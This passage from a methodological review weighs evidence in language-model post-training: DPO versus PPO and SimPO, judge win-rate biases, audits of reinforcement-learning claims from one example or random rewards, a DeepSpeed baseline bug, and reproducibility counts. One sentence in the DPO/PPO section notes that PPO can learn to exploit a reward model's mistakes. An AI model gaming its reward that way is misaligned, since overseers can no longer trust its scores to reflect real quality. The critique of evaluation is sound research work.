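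Going from 3% to 5% of the conversations more than doubled the final score. Part of that jump may come from longer training, because the team went through each portion only once in batches of 128, which makes about 49 updates at 3% and 81 at 5%. Several passes over the smaller portion might have closed some of the gap, in which case the true saving in data is larger. The team also reused settings tuned on the full dataset, which may have lowered the scores from the small portions.

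### DPO and reinforcement learning

The standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It repeatedly generates new answers, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the language model in small steps. The paper that introduced DPO reported that this simpler method also performed better. According to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), DPO had a win rate of about 61% on summarising Reddit posts and PPO 57%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

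Xu, Fu and colleagues disputed this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which favours PPO when it is well tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites their work in concluding that careful tuning can make PPO competitive or stronger on difficult tasks. The tuning is laborious, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) lists large batches, rescaled rewards and a slowly updated reference model among the techniques PPO needs. A team that didn't use them would have a weak PPO baseline, which could partly explain DPO's four-point lead.

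There is also a theoretical reason to expect PPO to get more from the same pairs. DPO learns only from the answers in a fixed dataset, so it can't teach the model a kind of good answer that the dataset lacks. PPO also learns from answers the model generates during training, so it can find and reward such an answer. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO therefore needs data covering whatever any model might say, while PPO needs data covering only what the best model would say. In effect the reward model supplies unlimited extra labels, much like pseudo-labelling with images. The risk is also the same, because if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar answers, PPO will learn to exploit its mistakes.

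Ivison, Wang and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that better preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PPO could still have an advantage, but someone with a limited budget would do well to improve the preference pairs first.

A newer experiment found a large advantage for online training, but only on the trained task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the min-p dispute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with SGRPO, an online method like PPO, solved 58.0% of the test problems, and the model trained with DPO solved 49.1%. On MATH, a harder set, they solved 26.6% and 26.5%. At 0.5 billion parameters, the SGRPO model did slightly worse than the DPO model on GSM8K.

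### Recent comparisons and the case for SimPO

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. This supports the larger study less strongly than it appears to, because the comparison has two weaknesses.

The test could detect only large improvements, so some variants may still beat DPO by a few points. DPO's accuracy varied by 2.3 points from seed to seed. The top variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points but did not pass the test, because with scores this spread out it needed a lead of about 6.

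Li also gave every method fixed settings, and those for SimPO were poor. SimPO trains a model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a margin of γ/β. Li set γ/β to 5, ten times the ratio that Gorbatovski and colleagues took from SimPO's creators. A margin of 5 means that the preferred answer's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, which is hardly achievable. Yet with the same settings and 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Some of that came from formatting, since a more lenient reading of the answers lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points.

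Comparisons with fixed settings are often treated as fair but can be unfair, because a method's best settings can vary with the model and task. Across six combinations of model and task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, so no single value is fair to DPO in all of them. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another new loss, holds all settings constant across models for fairness and uses β = 0.1 for DPO. One of its models is Llama 3.2 3B, trained on UltraFeedback, for which Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best β to be 0.01.

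Some recent work still reports an advantage for SimPO. Raheja and Pochhi treat it as established and ask why it exists. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) found SimPO ahead by 2 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 once answer length was controlled. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured how often a model ranks the two answers in a pair correctly, with five seeds, and SimPO led on one model while nearly tying on another. Beside the other comparisons, the picture is mixed:

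| Comparison | Measure | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate, length-controlled | 26.8% | 27.7% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics accuracy | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| Qu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, length-controlled | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Win rate, length-controlled | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Win rate, length-controlled | 41.8% | 44.0% |
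| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Gemma 2 9B | Win rate, length-controlled | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, first 8B model | Pairs ranked correctly | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, second 8B model | Pairs ranked correctly | 49.0% | 49.2% |

The 6-point lead on Gemma is the best evidence for SimPO. The ranking results are weaker than they look because all are close to the 50% that guessing would give.

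Qu and colleagues propose their own variant, which adjusts β during training to keep the learning signal steady. It beat DPO by 3.5 and 4.9 points, but they used the same learning rate for all methods, and some of their baselines look weak. On Llama 3 8B, IPO scored 8.6% and ORPO 6.4%, about the same as the 6.8% from supervised fine-tuning alone. IPO and ORPO both matched DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them on the same two datasets with a slightly newer Llama. The variant's gain may be real, but nobody has yet tested it against a DPO baseline whose learning rate and β were tuned separately.

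### What a judge's win rate can show

Win rates are easy to measure, and they track human opinion well across a wide range of models. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. This shows that the benchmark can tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is much weaker evidence that the benchmark can rank two models that share a starting point and a dataset and whose win rates differ by two points.

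Judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled win rate estimates statistically what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. This correction can change which method comes out ahead. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, DPO beat SimPO on the raw win rate, by 39.5% to 37.7% on Llama and 70.4% to 66.1% on Gemma. SimPO's answers were about 8% shorter, and it led on both models after the correction. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO led DPO by 4.9 points on the raw win rate and by 1.4 points with length controlled. The corrected figure is usually the better guide, but if some of the extra length was useful detail, the correction also removes credit for real quality.

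The choice of judge can matter even more. Qu and colleagues rescored the models released with SimPO on ArenaHard, using GPT-4.1 because the original judge was no longer available. The starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 26.4%. SimPO scored 20.1% and DPO 16.3%, and every other preference method also scored below the starting model, although preference training had raised scores on AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues conclude that results from the two judges may not be comparable. This is one re-evaluation of one set of models, but it means that a win rate measures agreement with a particular judge, and a method can raise its win rate by fitting that judge's preferences.

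Judge-based evaluations may also miss declines in abilities that their prompts do not test. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) ran SimPO-trained models on standard benchmarks. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 75.7% to 55.7%, and the Gemma model lost 15 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

A higher win rate also does not measure how many labels a method saves. Measuring that requires a learning curve over the number of preference pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues kept that number fixed. A tuned variant that only ties with DPO saves no labels at that dataset size.

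## Audits of published numbers: reinforcement learning from one example or from random rewards

In 2025, several papers reported that a language model can become far better at mathematics by training on a single problem, or even on random rewards. Much of the reported gain came from a low starting score. Under better test settings, the model's score before this training was about 15 percentage points higher than one of these papers had reported. Measured from that higher score, the gain shrinks by half for correct rewards and by more than two thirds for random rewards.

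This kind of audit compares a paper's score for its baseline, here the untrained model, with scores that other people have measured for the same model. It doesn't require training any models, so a small team can check many papers. It can show that a baseline was too low, but measuring the real gain requires also testing the trained model under the settings that gave the higher baseline score.

### Rewards that a program can check

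Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model of RLHF with a program. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and the program compares each final result with the known solution, which is the only label the problem needs. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, a relative of PPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then raises the probability of each correct answer with a weight of 1.7 and lowers the probability of each wrong answer with a weight of 0.6. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

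Nearly all the tests in this debate use mathematics problems. They are relevant to alignment training because it uses the same algorithms, supervised fine-tuning and software as mathematics training. The goals differ, though, because a program can check whether a mathematics solution is correct but not whether a response is honest or harmless.

### The claims of 2025

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 79.2%, compared with 78.6% after training on 1,209 problems. Taken at face value, this result reduces the number of labelled problems needed by a factor of more than 1,000.

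Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. In the random version, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, published early figures in May 2025 in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. In those figures, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 24.6 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with a single training example and 15.8 with random rewards. In the June paper, the corresponding gains were 29.1, 26.0 and 21.4 points.

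The false rewards that helped Qwen models mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so Shao and colleagues warned researchers not to test new methods on Qwen models alone.

### The audit and one case in numbers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including both of these. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the scores reported by Qwen's developers and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported too low a score for the starting model. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the score others had measured for the starting model. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable prompt or temperature, a tight limit on answer length, or a program that failed to recognise correct answers.

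*Spurious Rewards* shows how much this matters. Shao and colleagues gave untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table adds each gain in the June paper to 49.4% and then compares the result with 64.3%:

| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
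| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| The correct answer to one problem | 75.4% | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The version of the model that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 82.9%, higher than any of these.

### Whether better settings would raise both scores

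The last column assumes that better test settings would not have helped the trained models. If those settings added 15 points to every score, the original gains would be unchanged, but the model trained on correct rewards would score about 93%. That is hard to believe, because it is ten points higher than the score of the developers' own fine-tuned version.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also used the procedure that gave the untrained model 64.3% to test three other models, which research teams had made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. These models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, gains of 12 to 15 points. Shao and colleagues measured a score in the same range, 78.5%, after training on correct rewards. This suggests that better settings mainly help the untrained model, and that about half of the 29-point gain was real. The evidence is weaker for random rewards, because none of the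 three teams used them.

The closest thing to a reply is the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. The team acknowledges that papers report different baselines for the same model because it is so sensitive to the prompt. They found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Added to 49.4%, that makes 68.8%, two points below the score after training on random rewards. The team also reports that its findings hold with several prompts.

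Shao and colleagues have since moved closer to their critics. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they kept the figures of 29.1 and 21.4 points but added that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on false rewards as a routine control, so a new method would have to beat random rewards as well as the untrained model.

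### Seeds, prompts and decoding settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much test settings alone can change a score. They ran nine models on MATH-500 and two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. On AIME, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores on the two small sets varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. The same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Short limits on answer length also lowered scores by cutting off solutions.

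They then re-tested published models under one procedure, using ten seeds for the small sets and tuning the settings for each model. The results differed by starting model.

Several teams had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions from its larger model R1. One of them, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test, its three models beat the starting model's 28.7% on AIME 2024 by only 0.2 to 2.6 points, which is within the noise. DeepScaleR still showed a gain of about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

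The three models made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, far more than the noise. They gained 2 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but on the newer AIME 2025 problems none gained more than 2, and one model's score fell. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. Training a general Qwen model this way to produce OpenThinker raised its score from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH-500 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

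Hochlehnert and colleagues summarise their table as showing that reinforcement learning brings no meaningful gains. That is accurate for most of the models based on DeepSeek's models, but it understates the gains for those based on Qwen2.5-Math.

### What one training example adds

As a control, Wang and colleagues put their algebra problem and a solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training.

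Across six mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 22.4%. It averaged 37.4% with the example in the prompt, 40.2% after training on the example and 42.8% after training on all 1,209 problems. If the prompted model is the baseline, training on one example adds 2.8 points and training on the full set adds 5.4. One example therefore provides about half of the full set's benefit, rather than nearly all of it, as it does when the baseline is the unprompted model.

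The claim survives this check much better on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the average was 25.5% with the prompt alone, 35.0% after training on one example and 35.9% after training on the full set.

However, much of the smaller model's gain depended little on the label. When the team rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, the average rose from 17.6% to 29.2%, two thirds of the gain from one correctly labelled example. In another test, they replaced the solution with 929725, an answer the model never gave, so the model earned no rewards. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 36.0% to 64.4%. Training also included a term that encourages varied output, and training with that term alone raised the score to 63.4%.

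The untrained model put a final answer in the box on only 60% of MATH-500 problems. Its responses without a boxed answer rarely contained a correct one, since a judge model that ignored the box measured almost the same accuracy, 35.8%, as grading the boxed answers did. Early training seems to have taught the model to finish its solutions, which is useful but doesn't require any labels, whether 1,209 or one.

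Wang and colleagues found their example by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. Those labels count as data used under the rule that Perez and colleagues proposed for few-shot learning. The choice of example mattered less than this search suggests, though. When they trained the smaller model on each of 14 problems separately, 12 raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. They also reported results from the checkpoints with the best test scores, which inflates the results for both the single example and the full set.

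One example did less for models without Qwen's specialised training in mathematics. These are averages over the six tests:

| Starting model | Untrained | One example | 1,209 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

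### How random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues suggest that the improvement is a side effect of clipping, the GRPO rule that keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth, clipping ignores further pushes in that direction but still counts pushes in the opposite direction.

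For a token with a probability of 50%, the two limits balance. A token at 85% can't reach the upper limit, a rise of one fifth, because that would take it to 102%. Only the lower limit affects it, so updates from random rewards tend to make it more probable, and training therefore strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in Python code without running it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and it was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on false rewards, the model used code in more than 90% of its answers.

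More frequent use of code can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If the model had used code in every answer, and answers with and without code had each been right as often as before, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. The rest of the gain must have come from higher accuracy in one or both kinds of answer, perhaps because more of them reached a conclusion.

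*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly as a change in the entropy of the model's output, and argues that controlling entropy is not a substitute for real rewards.

### Test problems in the training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose contamination as another source of the gains. They suspected that test problems had been in the model's pretraining data, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems.

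This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the test problems. To test whether memory explains the gains from random rewards, the team generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of them. Correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones.

They conclude that random rewards work because of contamination, not mathematical skill. But novelty is not the only difference between the long sums with fractions and MATH-500. The sums give the model less chance to benefit from a habit such as reasoning in code, and the team scored them differently, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one. The results are consistent with contamination but don't rule out the other explanations.

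Two further results support the role of memory. On AIME 2025, whose problems are too new for the model to have seen, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified a group of components inside Qwen models that retrieve memorised solutions after training on false rewards.

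### Which models and tasks the claims hold for

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that the surprising results don't require contamination. They expected such results wherever a model is already good at a task, which they measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, its pass@1 is 25% but its pass@4 is 73%. A model with a high pass@k can often find the answer within k attempts, even if any single attempt is unreliable.

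They trained a general Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics and on logic puzzles. Here are some of the results, where Operation is one type of puzzle in the benchmark KOR-Bench and BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks:

| Model and test | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
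| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

Neither model could complete any Operation puzzle from its opening words, yet random rewards helped both models on these puzzles. On BBH, where Wu, Wang and colleagues rate both models as weaker, random rewards made them worse. Correct rewards were better than random ones in every row of the table. Training on one example generally helped with the kind of task the example came from, but it matched training on the full dataset only where the model was already strong.

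The baseline problem affects this study too. Its score for untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is 40.8%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Random rewards gain nothing over the higher figure, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 30 points to 6. Qwen's low starting score on the Operation puzzles may have a similar cause, although rewarding only the answer's format raised it by 10 points, compared with 26 for random rewards. Llama's 9-point gain is better evidence, because that model had already been trained to follow instructions.

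*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially designed problem improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than training on larger datasets does. The controls that Wang and colleagues used would test this well. If putting the same problem in the prompt or rewarding format alone helps as much, the training has saved few labels.

### A software bug in the baseline

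Sometimes the baseline is weak because of a fault that no one could detect from reading the paper. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined methods that mix supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage. Their inventors had reported that mixing gets more from the same data than the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. All five methods in the comparison used the same 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions.

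The fine-tuning baselines in several of these papers came from software with two bugs. The more harmful one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the software splits it into pieces, computes a correction to the weights for each piece and adds the corrections together. With one memory-saving option, DeepSpeed used only the correction from the first piece, so the baseline ignored part of its training data at every step. The mixed methods ran on other software without this bug.

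The second bug was in how the software averaged errors. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0, the average over all tokens is 1.1. The software instead took the average of the two averages, 1.5, which gave too much weight to short answers.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version three times. The faulty baseline averaged 48.3% over six tests. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. A separate program without the DeepSpeed bug scored 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

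With working software, the ranking reversed. These are average scores on mathematics tests, six for Qwen and five for Llama:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| SRFT (mixed) | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| HPT (mixed) | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT (mixed) | 51.8% | 17.0% |
| ReLIFT (mixed), re-run | 48.8% | 15.6% |
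| LUFFY (mixed), re-run | 46.3% | 14.4% |

A shortened version of the standard sequence, with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps, scored 55.6% on the Qwen model, 1.4 points below the full sequence's 57.0%. It used about half as much computation as LUFFY.

SRFT's baseline was weak because of its learning rate, not the bugs. The rate was a tenth of what the other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned with that rate, they got 48.3%, against 53.8% with the usual settings, a drop about as large as both bugs caused together.

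The comparison has some gaps. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and both scored lower than in their original papers. They copied the other three methods' scores, which on Llama came from tests with a different prompt format. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on three tests outside mathematics. A mixed stage might still help after proper fine-tuning, but none of the five papers tried that.

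Comparing published baselines would not easily have exposed these bugs, because several papers used the same faulty software and one copied its baseline from another. Rerunning the original code would have given the same low scores. Limozin and colleagues found the fault by running the baseline in independently written software, much as Raff recommends. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and also affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, which are general tools for fine-tuning language models. It may therefore have weakened fine-tuning baselines in alignment research as well, wherever researchers used the same memory-saving option.

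## Counts over many papers: how often results can be reproduced

The re-runs described so far mostly tested methods that critics had a reason to pick. Other studies have counted how many results could be reproduced across a whole field or conference, and found rates from under 10% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from different definitions of success. Nearly all of these studies checked only whether results could be reproduced, which is little evidence of whether a gain would survive a fair comparison. One team studying recommender systems checked both. It could reproduce 7 of 18 papers, and simple methods often beat 6 of those 7.

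### Reimplementing 255 papers

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports attempts to reimplement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code. A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The test was lenient about size, so a claimed 700-fold speed-up counted as confirmed if Raff measured a 300-fold one. By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

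Across all 255 papers, readability had the strongest statistical link with success. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper to write a nearly complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This measure is partly circular, because people reread papers they are struggling to reproduce. Raff also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, and with those that had more tables and fewer equations. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a significant difference. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, which is a bad sign for the reproducibility of research on large language models.

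Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not, and he calls a reply the most predictive single attribute in the study. Replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who answer questions may also write more complete papers. Overall, Raff reproduced only 46% of these 50 papers, compared with 68% of the other 205, probably because he wrote mostly when stuck.

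The 63.5% is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. Raff attempted all the reproductions alone, often to add well-known algorithms to a software library, and textbooks or lecture notes already explained some of these algorithms. He rarely suspected that a result was false and blamed most failures on missing steps, unclear notation or unstated settings.

A pass is also little evidence that a paper's baselines were strong. When a paper compared algorithms, Raff checked whether the new one ranked about as well as reported against the same competitors, so a method that had only ever beaten poorly chosen competitors could pass. Raff acknowledges that the higher pass rate of experimental papers does not resolve the concern about badly tuned baselines.

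### Recommender systems: reproduced, then beaten

A recommender system ranks items such as films or articles for each user, based on what people chose before. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from four conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task. They counted seven as reproducible, meaning that they could get working code and at least one of the paper's datasets, including the division into training and test data.

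They then ran those seven methods on the original data with the settings their creators had reported. As baselines they used nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend what similar users chose or items similar to a user's earlier choices, and two simple graph methods. They tried 35 settings for each. The table gives the share of held-out choices that appeared in the recommended list:

| Neural method | Dataset | List length | Neural method's score | Best simple baseline |
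|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a | 5 | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| CMN | Epinions | 5 | 42.0% | 54.3% |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a | 50 | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| NeuMF | Pinterest | 5 | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| NeuMF | MovieLens | 5 | 54.9% | 49.2% |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens | 20 | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix | 20 | 26.3% | 22.0% |

On Epinions, the winning baseline recommended the same popular items to everybody. NeuMF beat these baselines on MovieLens, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, scored higher, at 55.9%. Only Mult-VAE consistently beat all the simple baselines. On Netflix, it led SLIM by less than a percentage point on this measure, and the lead disappeared on another measure that gives more credit for items near the top of the list.

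SpectralCF's reported gain could be reproduced, but it disappeared when the data were split differently. On the split its creators had published, SpectralCF beat the best baseline by 50%. But that test set contained far more choices of popular items than a random split would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the method did about as well as recommending the most popular items to everyone. Raff raised a similar concern in The Gradient, citing a conference paper whose results replicated but changed dramatically when the setup changed slightly.

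If Mult-VAE counts as a success, 1 of the 7 reproducible papers survived. Whether the other 11 would survive is unknown, so the share of all 18 that would survive could be anywhere from 6%, if all 11 failed, to 67%, if all 11 held up. The 39% reproduction rate does not narrow that range.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the team's earlier study to 26 papers. Twelve had a reproducible setup, though the team did not reproduce the exact numbers for 3 of them. Simple methods beat the proposed methods in 8 of the 12. Adding older machine learning models such as SLIM to the baselines raised this to 11, and the remaining method was clearly better on only one dataset.

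The comparison slightly favours the baselines. Each neural method was compared with several baselines, and the best of several scores is partly luck. That could matter for NeuMF on Pinterest, where the gap is under a point, but not for gaps of ten points. The baselines were also newly tuned, while the neural methods kept their published settings, though those settings had been chosen for the same datasets. These papers claimed better recommendations from the same data, which is relevant to data efficiency, but none of the comparisons measured whether a method needed less data.

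### What sharing code and data adds

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped 8 of the 30 because they could not access the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They used the original code where they could find it and did not contact the authors.

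Of the 22 papers, 6 were fully reproduced and 5 were partly reproduced. Another 6 attempts failed and 5 produced no result. Counting partial reproductions as successes and attempts without a result as failures, the reproduction rate was 50%. It was 86% for papers that shared code and data (6 of 7) and 33% for papers that shared only data (5 of 15). With so few papers, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference.

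The standard for "partly reproduced" was also low. The team counted one paper as a partial success after completing 8 of its 68 experiments, only 1 of which agreed with the paper. A full success required only that every completed experiment agree, so another paper qualified although the team had completed just one of its ten experiments. Other teams that simply ran the code researchers had shared got much lower rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite three such studies, with rates of 25%, 26% and 32%.

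The condition of the code hardly mattered as long as it was readable, because the team could fill in missing parts. Problems with data were worse. The attempt failed in all five cases where the online dataset did not match the one in the paper, and in all four where the paper did not explain how the data was split into training, validation and test sets.

These results are consistent with Raff's finding that releasing code made no difference, because Raff deliberately never looked at the released code. Gundersen and colleagues argue that Raff's reproduction rate of 63.5% is probably too high for the field, since Raff knew the kinds of algorithm involved and got better with practice. Their own rate is probably too high as well, because they sampled famous papers. All the papers in their sample predate the reproducibility checklists that major conferences now use, so today's rate may be higher.

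### Coding agents and ICML 2026

In July 2026, two projects used AI agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The company SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the agents completed re-runs for 105 papers and typically confirmed 28% to 30% of a paper's claims. The share rose to between 42% and 50% when experiments that the agents did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for were left out, so much of the apparent failure was due to a lack of testing.

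Only 8 papers had more than 80% of their claims confirmed, and 34 had more than 40%. 机器之心 counts these out of the 105 re-runs, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so the share above 80% is 8% or 9%. 程 also points out that missing files and outdated software cause many failures, so a failed re-run is not evidence of fraud. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available.

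One discrepancy involved an efficiency claim. A paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Finding this kind of discrepancy doesn't require a new training run or a judgement about baselines.

The other project, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), was much larger. From July 15 to August 2, it invited anyone to try reproducing an ICML paper with a coding agent and publish a logbook of the results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. For 51% of the papers, at least one claim was judged verified. Only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced, and 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested.

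The 51% looks much better than SAI's results because it includes any paper with at least one verified claim. Under stricter criteria, the two projects' results are close, with 12% of papers fully reproduced in one and 8% or 9% mostly reproduced in the other. The remaining papers can't all be counted as failures, because many had missing materials or were tested only at small scale.

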